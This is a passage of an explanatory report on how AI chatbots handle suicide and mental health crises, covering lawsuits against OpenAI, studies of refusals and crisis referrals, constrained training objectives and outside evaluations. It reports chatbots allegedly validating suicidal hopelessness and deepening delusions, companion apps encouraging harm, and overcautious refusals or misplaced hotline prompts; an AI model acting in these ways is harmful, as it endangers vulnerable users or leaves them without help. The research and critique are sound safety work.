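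OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

Full transcripts could show how often ChatGPT replied safely, when it first agreed with Adam's hopelessness, and what he wrote next, but not how he would have responded to different replies.

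### What the later lawsuits add

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Some concern deaths by suicide, and others concern psychotic episodes that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. The lawsuits accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o without adequate attention to safety, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

One plaintiff, Jacob Lee Irwin of Wisconsin, is suing on his own behalf. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI gave consumers no warning and that the harm to Irwin was the predictable result of deliberate design choices. The Raines' first complaint contains almost the same sentence, and the same organisation helps to represent them. The repeated wording reflects shared lawyers and is not independent evidence about how OpenAI trained the model. The individual conversations could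 provide independent evidence if they contained the same pattern.

A June 2026 lawsuit makes a more specific claim about changes to the model. Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI after her daughter Alice died by suicide at 24. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) describes the allegations. When Alice first mentioned suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT told her to contact a crisis line or emergency services. As OpenAI made ChatGPT sound more human, the chatbot allegedly began to act like a friend or therapist, criticise her partner, and validate her suicidal thoughts. It still sometimes suggested a crisis line, but allegedly agreed when she said crisis lines did not help.

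Carrier compares how different versions of ChatGPT responded to the same user, which most of the other public allegations do not. But Alice's circumstances changed over that period, and she shared more personal information with the chatbot. OpenAI could check whether the versions respond differently by giving both the same messages, though this would not show whether approval training, new instructions or memory caused any difference. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version Alice used is no longer available.

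Carrier wants the court to make OpenAI automatically end conversations about self-harm and display warnings. These remedies would add safeguards without changing the model's training. Florida also sued OpenAI that month, the first US state to do so, accusing it of addicting young users and offering guidance on self-harm, among other things. The addiction claim concerns engagement, which may or may not have influenced how OpenAI trained its models.

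In a July 2026 lawsuit, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that a lack of safeguards allowed ChatGPT to deepen his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Reinforcing a delusion would be consistent with sycophancy, but the defect he alleges is the lack of safeguards.

Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits in October 2026. Two are on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Both are now recovering. The third concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family says he had no history of mental health problems, and that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

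If ChatGPT raised these ideas unprompted, sycophancy would be a poor explanation for how the conversations began, because a sycophantic model follows the user's views. ChatGPT might have learned the ideas from its original training text, and a reward for engagement could then have encouraged it to continue. But "unprompted" is the lawyers' description, and the full conversations might show that an earlier question prompted the ideas. The lawyers also say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. This may weaken a defence like the one OpenAI used against the Raines, but it does not establish that the chatbot caused his death.

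### What the courts have and have not decided

In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI in California's state courts. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Coordination lets one judge manage cases that raise similar questions, but does not decide whether the claims are true. By June the proceeding included 18 lawsuits, according to Carrier's lawyers, and Tech Justice Law expects its October cases to join them.

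In another procedural decision, a federal judge refused in April to pause a separate case while the state cases continued, because those cases would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

As of early December 2026, the court appears not to have ruled on the merits of the Raines' case or publicly set a trial date. It has not decided whether ChatGPT counts as a product, whether its replies are protected speech, or whether Section 230 applies. The *Garcia* court let similar claims proceed against a different company, but it assumed that the allegations were true and did not find that approval training, or any other design choice, caused a death.

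## What happens when models refuse or only give a hotline number

Kristie Carrier, one of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI, wants a court to make the company end conversations about self-harm automatically. A chatbot that followed such a rule would have little chance to endorse a user's hopelessness. Replying with only a hotline number offers a developer similar protection. In both cases the developer ignores what the user would have liked. But the user may have nobody else to talk to that night and may not call the number.

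### The argument against avoidance

In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that some chatbots respond to crises in ways that mainly protect their developers from liability. These chatbots readily answer a question about how to feel less sad, but respond to a more alarming message with a refusal or a standard referral. A teenager describing their distress for the first time may feel dismissed by a template with a phone number and become less willing to tell anyone else. Other users may already have had a bad experience with the service the chatbot recommends.

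Kaveladze and colleagues propose that chatbots instead act like community helpers, or gatekeepers. These are teachers, religious leaders and other people without clinical qualifications who are trained to notice warning signs, talk with the person and connect them with care. A chatbot in this role would ask directly about risk and keep talking with the user before and during a referral. It would also work out a feasible next step with the user, such as a local peer-support group or help with housing, and could let them rehearse a call to a crisis line. It would tell the user that trained people are more reliable than AI.

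During at least part of the writing, seven of the paper's authors worked for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot. Microsoft Research also supported the work. Two other authors work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The paper discloses these ties. Both companies could gain from its proposals, which include legal protection for developers who follow agreed design guidelines and a model of help much like the one LivingWorks teaches.

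These interests do not make the argument wrong, but the paper is an opinion piece and does not test a chatbot in the helper role. Some of its evidence about users comes from the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, all ten of whom co-wrote this paper.

### The argument for firm limits

Kaveladze and colleagues concede that avoidance protects users from unreliable guidance. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which chatbots missed indirect hints of risk, and one in which unsafe content increased as conversations went on. A chatbot that stops early has fewer chances to write something harmful.

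Dependence is another concern. Zuromski and colleagues warn that young people who find a chatbot warm and validating may believe they are getting enough help and put off telling a parent or professional while their symptoms get worse. One respondent in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues repeatedly turned to chatbots for help with daily functioning, such as getting out of bed, and was embarrassed about it. Ajmani and colleagues point out that crisis lines have frequent callers too, so the problem is not unique to AI.

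Some mental health professionals believe that a chatbot should simply refer users to human help. One professional whom Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* based this view on the principle of doing no harm. She argued that a referral is the safest default because nobody knows how a user will interpret a chatbot's reply. She also noted that therapists sometimes upset clients by calling for emergency help but can often repair the relationship afterwards, and she doubted that an AI could do the same.

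These are good reasons to limit what a chatbot does in a crisis, but they do not show that a bare refusal is the safest limit. A refusal does not get the user human help if they then contact no one. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time, so it is unknown whether supportive replies delay other help. Age may explain some of the disagreement. The review by Zuromski and colleagues concerns people under 18, while Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents and accept stricter safeguards for younger children.

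### Fewer refusals, but not always safer replies

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on three datasets: 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 social media posts from a collection about self-harm, and 243 posts from X that annotators had labelled as self-harm.

Each model answered the posts under four conditions. It received the post alone, with labels describing the suicidal or self-harm content, with a response protocol developed with clinicians, or with both. An AI judge then decided whether the reply had engaged with the person. A referral counted as a refusal only if it replaced a substantive answer. Another AI judge checked each reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving inaccurate information or affirming harmful beliefs. The researchers classed a reply as risky if it had at least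 one fault.

When the models received only the post, a few accounted for most of the refusals. Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21 to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with about 10 to 19%, while most of the others rarely refused. Risky replies were far more widespread, making up 18 to 64% of replies to the Reddit posts, depending on the model. The main fault was inattention to what the person had disclosed, so eliminating refusals would have left most of the risky replies unchanged.

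Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal ideation made them refuse less. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its share of risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On the same posts, the share of risky replies rose in four of the eight models, including Llama, and did not fall significantly in any. Results on the other two datasets were more mixed. On the posts from X, Gemma-3-27B overlooked the person's distress less often, but the share of its replies containing inaccurate information, such as irrelevant support services and unnecessary advice to escalate, rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Suppressing refusal alone did not reliably make replies safer either.

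The clinicians' protocol worked much better. It distinguished three levels of concern and explained how to acknowledge the disclosure, check immediate safety and help the person find support. It lowered risk in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset and reduced refusals in the models that had refused often. When the models received both the protocol and the labels, about 2 to 3% of their replies to the Reddit posts were risky.

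Training on user approval could make a model more talkative without making it more careful, because users who dislike refusals may reward almost any reply that engages with them. Unlike the protocol the models were given, a thumbs-down on a refusal doesn't specify what a good reply should contain.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The same team developed the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so some of the gain may reflect how closely the replies followed the team's own standards. AI judges scored the replies, most of the models were small, and each test used a single post rather than a conversation. Goel and colleagues also caution that a lower risk score does not show that a suicidal person would find the reply supportive or seek help because of it.

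### Withdrawing without refusing

A chatbot can also withdraw from a conversation while remaining polite and sympathetic. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The clients disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, including hopelessness, a depression diagnosis and past suicidal ideation. The participants worded each disclosure themselves and marked what the model's reply contained, producing 829 rated replies.

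Nearly every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 41% named a specific resource, and just 14% invited the client to say more about the problem. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-injury in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of what it would have been in the first. Meanwhile, the replies became more likely to name the danger explicitly. A client who had just made seven painful disclosures might therefore be told that the situation was serious but no longer be asked about it.

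Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal in response to risk, but each message added a risk factor, so risk and conversation length increased together. The study had no equally long conversations without risk factors, so the model might also have invited less discussion as a harmless conversation got longer. Only one person rated each reply, and the result may not apply to other models.

A chatbot's continued questions can also make a user feel worse, so more invitations to keep talking are not always better. A developer who counted invitations could not distinguish a question about what would help a user stay safe tonight from one that merely prolongs the session.

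### Crisis resources in the wrong place

Crisis resources can also be disruptive when a person is not in immediate danger. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions. The sessions used prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients revisit a traumatic memory with a therapist. Patients learn that they can endure the distress without avoiding the memory or being told repeatedly that they are safe.

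In one session, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told a client who was recalling a car accident to breathe and focus on the room, then recommended emergency services or a crisis line if the feelings became unmanageable. This interrupted the exercise, in which the client was meant to keep the memory in mind. A panel of three AI judges flagged 274 cases of misplaced crisis resources: 139 from Gemini, 83 from Qwen 3.5, 50 from GPT-OSS-20B and 2 from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

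Suhas and colleagues blame safety training in their title, but they did not compare versions of a model with and without it. The large differences between models suggest that such interruptions are avoidable. The judges also disagreed about what was therapeutically appropriate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strictest judge gave an average of 0.52 and the most lenient 0.90. No clinicians checked their ratings of the replies.

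In another test, the models helped clients question unhelpful thoughts, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers took 29 exercises about everyday matters such as housework and sleep, and added a statement that the client had been having thoughts of self-harm or was otherwise in distress. Sonnet added safety content in 31% of these exercises, up from 0.7% in the ordinary ones, while Gemini and Qwen never did. Suhas and colleagues treat Sonnet's additions as interference with the exercise. But a therapist has good reason to pause and ask when a client mentions thoughts of self-harm, so some of these additions may have been better practice than continuing the exercise.

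The exposure sessions are stronger evidence of a problem because the clients were describing past events. A system that offers a hotline whenever it detects distressing words will interrupt many people who are not currently in danger. Some of them may learn to ignore the hotline before they need it, although the study did not test this.

### How users and professionals receive refusals

In August 2025, Tang and colleagues asked 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to rate the psychological effect of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint. Ratings varied widely within each group, and with so few people, the difference between the averages could easily be due to chance.

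Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced such a refusal themselves. All the participants rated scenarios that the researchers based on news stories and Reddit posts, which mostly described bad experiences. The refusals also concerned mental health in general, including requests for companionship or relationship advice. The figures therefore can't show how suicidal users would rate a referral-only reply like the one to the woman in the opening example.

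Participants rated the long-term effects of refusals at 4.07 on average and the immediate effects at 3.49. One user said he was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided the advice was right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow.

Others remained dissatisfied for reasons largely unrelated to wanting an unsafe answer. When one man mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot said it could not give medical advice. He found this patronising and felt that the chatbot was no longer on his side. A woman said that refusals made her feel ashamed, as though she had done something wrong. She avoided 988 because it had once checked her location and she feared that a call could bring the police to her door.

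The same woman found soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere in friendly language, harder to recognise than blunt ones. She came to prefer blunt refusals because she at least knew what had happened. She liked a message from the companion app Replika saying that it was still learning to discuss a topic, because it attributed the limit to the app rather than to her. Another user responded to refusals by switching chatbots. Refusing may therefore only move the conversation to a competitor's chatbot, whose safeguards could be better or worse.

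Professionals generally supported referrals but recognised that a referral could feel like rejection. One said a hopeless person might conclude that even the AI did not want to help. Another compared giving only a crisis number to hanging up on someone, and suggested asking which of two services the person would be more likely to use. Having a choice might remind the person that they still have some control, though Tang and colleagues did not test whether offering one makes people more likely to call.

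### Do people use the crisis line a chatbot offers?

Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, an American service that offers counselling by text message. They argue that giving a suicidal young person a hotline number is necessary but not enough. They cite the survey by Ajmani and colleagues as an example of people not calling despite a chatbot's referrals. None of its 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline.

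This result is weaker than it sounds in the review. There are no transcripts, so nobody knows how many respondents had received a referral. Few had been actively suicidal, and others had sought help with a breakup, anxiety or a physical symptom, for which a suicide hotline may have seemed irrelevant. Many had never tried a helpline, so they were probably less inclined to call one than people in crisis are in general.

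One respondent who was frustrated by repeated referrals went to sleep, though Ajmani and colleagues point out that sleep can also be a sign that a crisis has eased. They cite research on search engines that also found helpline notices did little to get people to call.

A low rate of calling could still matter for a widely used product. Even if chatbots had offered a crisis line to all 53 people, and those people were typical of users in crisis, zero calls among them would be compatible with about 5% of such users calling. Of the 1.2 million people a week implied by OpenAI's 2025 estimate, 5% would be 60,000 callers. This is only an illustration, but it is a reason for developers to keep the hotline number even though most people ignore it.

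How often users click or call when a chatbot refers them to a hotline is unknown because AI companies hold that data. Zuromski and colleagues found no published figures for young people. Their review describes a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong, and such errors may also make users less likely to click or call.

Zuromski and colleagues suggest that chatbots could ask why a user is reluctant to call and respond to that concern. They also propose warm handoffs to a counsellor. Interventions similar to the first proposal have shown promise in increasing the use of crisis services outside chatbots, but researchers have not tested either approach with chatbots and young people. Crisis Text Line could gain users from such handoffs, but its staff have also seen what happens after a referral succeeds.

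### What crisis lines do for people who call

The evidence that crisis lines help is encouraging but mostly weak. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and 2018. The reviewers judged 80% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, and only two were randomised trials. About half measured effects only during the contact or at its end.

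In one of these studies, raters listened to 100 recorded calls to an Australian line for young people. Suicidal ideation decreased significantly and the callers' mental state improved, although 14% were still suicidal at the end. A more recent scoping review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, and all reported less suicidal distress after calls. For text services, Zuromski and colleagues report that distress falls in the short term, but they consider the evidence on suicidal thoughts and behaviour insufficient.

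People often call crisis lines when they feel at their worst, so some would have felt better an hour later even without calling. Researchers can't reasonably turn suicidal callers away to create a comparison group, so the strongest trial in the review by Hoffberg and colleagues compared counsellors who had taken a suicide intervention course with those who had not yet taken it. Observers monitored 1,507 calls to the American Lifeline network. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors had 74% higher odds of becoming less suicidal during the call, and were also more likely to become less depressed and more hopeful.

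The trial is good evidence that the way a helper responds makes a difference, though it does not show how calling compares with not calling. The trained counsellors were more likely to explore callers' reasons for living and their ambivalence about dying. A referral-only reply leaves this exploration to the counsellor, so a user who never calls does not get it.

Human helpers also make mistakes. In the American study of 1,431 crisis calls, helpers did not ask half of the callers about suicidal ideation, and 15.6% of calls fell below minimum standards. In two cases, the researchers listening in had to start an emergency rescue because the helper had not. A chatbot should therefore not assume that its responsibility ends with the referral, and could ask a returning user whether the call helped.

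### When a user's disapproval is useful

A thumbs-down on a refusal may come from someone who wanted information about methods, someone the chatbot misunderstood, or someone who has already called the hotline and found it unhelpful. The reward model receives the same signal in each case, but only the last two cases show a problem the developer should fix.

Users' disapproval should not decide whether a chatbot gives out method information, agrees that a life will never improve, or recommends emergency care when someone is in immediate danger. Even Kaveladze and colleagues, who want chatbots to respect users' choices, would keep that recommendation when users push back. The man who came to agree with ChatGPT's advice also shows that users can change their minds about a response.

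Users know some things better than any developer or clinician, such as what they meant by an ambiguous remark, whether they can afford the suggested service, and whether a reply made them feel ashamed. The woman in Tang's study, for example, said she was afraid to call 988. Without relaxing a safety rule, a chatbot could respond to that fear by explaining accurately when a crisis line might involve emergency services, or by helping her think of someone else to contact.

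A developer could learn more from a user's brief explanation than from a click on a rating button, but a questionnaire during a crisis would burden the user. The developer could also ask people who are not in crisis to compare two replies that keep the same limits and offer the same help but are worded differently. If they consistently find one reply shaming, the developer can use the other without making the chatbot more permissive.

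## Training methods that put limits on user approval

A developer can train a chatbot with user approval as a reward while setting a maximum rate of safety violations. This lets users' ratings influence how the chatbot words its replies without determining whether it agrees with a user that life is hopeless.

### Turning a limit into a penalty

The training objective then has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] while keeping E[c(x, y) | crisis] ≤ d

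As before, x is the user's message, y is a reply and r(x, y) is the reply's approval score. E means the average over the chatbot's replies. The violation score c(x, y) is 1 if the reply breaks a safety rule, for example by endorsing hopelessness, and 0 otherwise. The bar before "crisis" restricts the second average to conversations with people in crisis, and d is the highest violation rate the developer will accept, such as 1%.

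That restriction is essential because crisis conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal ideation or intent. If the developer averaged over all messages, a chatbot could endorse hopelessness in reply to every such message and still stay far below a 1% limit.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) credits this kind of objective to Safe-RLHF, a 2023 method that maximises helpfulness subject to limits on harm. Training algorithms often handle the limit by turning it into a penalty. In crisis conversations, they maximise

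r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

The penalty weight λ (lambda) is the number of approval points subtracted for each violation. The algorithm raises λ if the violation rate is above d and can lower it again if the rate is below d.

In the earlier invented example, users in crisis gave the endorsing reply a lead of 0.85 points, and training at β = 0.2 raised its share from 5% to 78%. A penalty of 1.18 turns that lead into a deficit of 0.33. Training then multiplies the reply's odds by exp(−0.33/0.2), or about 0.19, which cuts its share from 5% to 1%. Users' ratings would still affect the choice between two engaged safe replies, because neither incurs the penalty.

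*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected violation score exceeds the limit. The paper argues that if developers instead adjust λ during training, the mathematical guarantee covers only an average of the model's successive versions, and that they cannot average a large model's parameters in this way.

Even with the fixed penalty, the limit applies to the average across replies. Suppose a tenth of crisis conversations are with teenagers, and the chatbot endorses hopelessness in 10% of those and in none of the others. The overall rate is 1%, so the developer has met the limit while failing teenagers badly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* rejects a limit on every single reply because it would make training brittle. If the developer can identify risky cases, such as teenagers and long conversations, setting separate limits for them would be a compromise.

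A model can also break the limit during training even if the final version respects it, which matters because people may test or use the intermediate versions. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers a method for keeping all of these versions within the limits with high probability. The method uses human judgements to estimate how close a model is to each limit, so the guarantee depends on the quality of those judgements.

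### How the limit can fail

The penalty works only if software detects the crisis and a judge, usually another model, scores violations correctly. The table extends the invented example, with β = 0.2 and a penalty of 1.18 wherever one applies.

| Situation | Share of endorsing replies to users in crisis |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 78% |
| Penalty, with perfect detection and scoring | 1% |
| The detector misses one crisis conversation in ten | 9% |
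| The judge gives endorsing replies half the correct violation score | 16% |
| The judge misses one in five endorsing replies because of their wording | 42% |

A judge's errors do the most damage when it misses certain wordings, because training makes those wordings more common. Suppose the judge passes one-fifth of the endorsing replies that the chatbot gives before training. Those replies keep their full advantage in user approval, so they become more common while the other endorsing replies become rarer. The judge's measured violation rate would then be about 0.5%, and the developer would believe the limit was working. An error of this size is realistic, since the AI judges tested by Bentley and colleagues missed 15 to 23% of the ratings of high potential for harm.

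An undetected crisis is dangerous when the reward model still picks up signs that the detector misses. If both missed them, the conversation would look ordinary, and training would make the endorsing reply rare. Such a mismatch is plausible because the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out susceptible users from small background details. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the detector at least as much of the conversation as the reward model sees. OpenAI's safety summaries may also help because they carry signs of risk between conversations. Clinicians advised OpenAI on when to create these summaries and how long the model should use them.

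A large penalty can also fail to make the safe option score highest. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes an emotional-support chatbot that chooses between strategies, with a penalty meant to favour crisis intervention when a user is at high risk. Crisis intervention scored highest in 90.8% of 938 high-risk test samples, but another strategy scored at least as well in the other 86 or so.

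### An experiment on empathy and safety

A developer can instead give approval and safety fixed weights and add them together. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The researchers surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years (124 university students and 211 people from an online research platform). Empathy was what mattered most in therapy for 62.7% of them. The survey did not offer safety as an option, so the researchers added it as a requirement of clinical practice.

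The researchers turned 150 of the surveys into patient profiles and had GPT-5 play these patients. The 335 people themselves never saw the chatbot's replies. For each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums on Reddit, the simulated patients ranked five replies on criteria such as empathy and safety. The researchers trained some versions of the model on the empathy rankings alone and others on both the empathy and safety rankings. The main combined version weighted the two equally.

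They then compared seven models on 600 posts held out of training. Fifty simulated patients chose the better reply from each pair of models. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won, so 62.6% for safety does not mean that 62.6% of its replies were safe.

| Training | Wins on empathy | Wins on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy preferences only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy preferences, with a safety score added | 77.6% | 62.6% |
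| Empathy and safety preferences trained together | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Two separately trained models, merged | 52.5% | 58.4% |

Adding the safety score lowered empathy by 16 points and raised safety by about 15. The model trained on empathy alone still did slightly better on safety than the original Mistral, but worse than the versions also trained on safety. The conflict between empathy and safety was milder here than in the invented example, perhaps because these were ordinary posts about mental health and the raters were simulated patients, not people in a suicidal crisis.

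The results also show how fixed weights can dilute safety. A version trained on five therapeutic qualities plus safety won 52.3% of its safety comparisons, not significantly more than the original model's 46.8%. Because the method is a weighted sum with no equivalent of d, it can't guarantee that a model won't sacrifice safety to please patients. Beikzadeh and colleagues write that including safety in the reward prevents this, and that safety must be a hard constraint.

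Six licensed clinicians compared this six-part version with the original Mistral on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained version on every criterion, but by smaller margins on safety, where their agreement was also poor (0.184, where 1 is perfect agreement). They did not judge the version trained only on empathy, so the 16-point loss and 15-point gain are based only on GPT-5's judgments.

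### What the companies do

OpenAI introduced a training method called "safe completions" with GPT-5. OpenAI says it teaches the model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, a verbal description close to the constrained objective. The model may give a partial or general answer where the details could be unsafe.

For its October 2025 update, OpenAI wrote guides to ideal and undesired behaviour in sensitive conversations and asked outside clinicians to review its definitions. It then trained the model further and tested it against the guides. It did not say what weight, if any, user approval had in this training, so the figures in the table below show how the replies changed but not whether a limit on user approval caused the change.

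| Result | Who defined a good reply | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5 complied in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version | OpenAI, with clinicians' review | OpenAI's automated graders |
| OpenAI: 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, in a sample of 630 | OpenAI, with clinicians' review | Clinicians working with OpenAI |
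| OpenAI: 65% fewer replies that fell short in real use | OpenAI, with clinicians' review | OpenAI's own estimate |
| Anthropic: appropriate behaviour in 86% of longer test scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic, with advice from in-house experts | Anthropic |

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in practice. The 65% figure concerns real use, but it is a relative reduction, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. The figure also excludes bad replies in crisis conversations that the company's systems failed to find.

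Anthropic adds a safeguard outside the model's training. When a classifier detects signs of suicidal ideation in a Claude.ai conversation, including in fiction, a banner offers a helpline or a chat with a trained person. ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts. The banner doesn't depend on what Claude writes, so it can appear even if the reply is poor, but it cannot correct a reply that endorses the user's hopelessness.

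Anthropic also checks that its safeguards do not make Claude avoid discussing suicide and self-harm. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless single requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research, so blanket refusal cannot explain its high safety scores on single messages.

These figures are about a year old, and newer ones are less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes its standard safety test results as mixed compared with the previous model. The tests cover several kinds of harmful request, user wellbeing and bias, so the summary alone doesn't show whether replies about suicide improved. Anthropic replaced the 5.1 models within about ten weeks, and Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on 11 November.

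In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Such a ban protects teenagers only if the company can identify them, and it does not change the replies adults receive. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be adults but relies mainly on what users say about their age. It disables an account if a user mentions being under 18 and a review confirms it.

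### Tests from outside the companies

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the May 2026 version of the test that Bentley and colleagues had checked against clinicians' ratings. This version has 100 simulated users instead of ten, of whom 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Each talks to the chatbot twice, for up to 30 turns. An AI judge then answers up to 35 short questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious faults. The answers show developers which fault lowered a rating.

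Belli and colleagues ran VERA-MH on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They publish a grid of 20 results for each model and no overall score, so a kind tone cannot make up for failing to ask about suicide. They warn that a company could train its model to do well with the 100 published users, since every run uses the same ones. Spring Health, the company behind the test, also has a commercial interest. Its *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) urges employers and policymakers to require the standard when they adopt AI.

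The largest of these evaluations found clear progress. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges checked for. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users reach human support more often than models such as GPT-4o did.

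The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that it was about the user, and occasionally with farewell messages. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that replies increasingly combined such help with a suggestion to seek support. Training that rewards this suggestion without penalising the harmful help could make the combination more common.

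OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised data on how people use their chatbots, which made the simulated users more realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also gave it special access to their systems. Transluce discloses these arrangements and has released its transcripts so that others can check its judgements. It found that, apart from crisis banners, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the versions of the models sold to software developers. This matters for VERA-MH, which tests only the developer versions.

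The company mpathic tested models with 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the six models tested generally did better when the risk was explicit than when it was indirect. According to GeekWire, GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding harm but was not always proactive enough. A training penalty on violations could produce this pattern if the list of violations left out omissions, such as failing to ask about suicide.

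### Assistants and companion apps

Most of these tests concern general assistants. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compares four general assistants with two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. They used the public version of each product and tested three Character.AI characters: a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader".

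A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, either with passive suicidal thoughts or with an explicit plan. Each chatbot had 120 conversations of 20 turns, for a total of 960 conversations. GPT-5.4 checked the conversations for nine harmful behaviours, including validating harmful beliefs, and seven protective ones. The table shows how often it recorded at least five instances of harmful behaviour in a conversation.

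| Chatbot | Type | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | Companion | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | Companion | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | Companion | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | Assistant | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Assistant | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Assistant | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Assistant | 10.0% |

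The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful instances per conversation, and the assistants averaged 5.0. Grok accounted for much of the assistants' total, and the other three averaged about 2.7. Even Claude had at least one harmful instance in 46.7% of conversations.

Once users had an explicit plan, GPT-5.5 improved. Its rate on the table's measure fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. The companion apps validated harmful beliefs more often at this stage (2.73 instances per conversation, up from 1.91) and became more likely to encourage action.

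Chatbots that recognised a crisis did not always reply safely. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but had one of the highest rates of harm. The companion apps often listened without judgement but gave crisis referrals less often than the assistants (5.4% against 82.9%). In the constrained objective, these would be failures of c or λ, not of crisis detection.

Liao and colleagues describe companion apps as products designed for engagement and call the apps' harm structural. But they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of training, instructions and product design using the data. Grok's result is also evidence against a simple division between companions and assistants.

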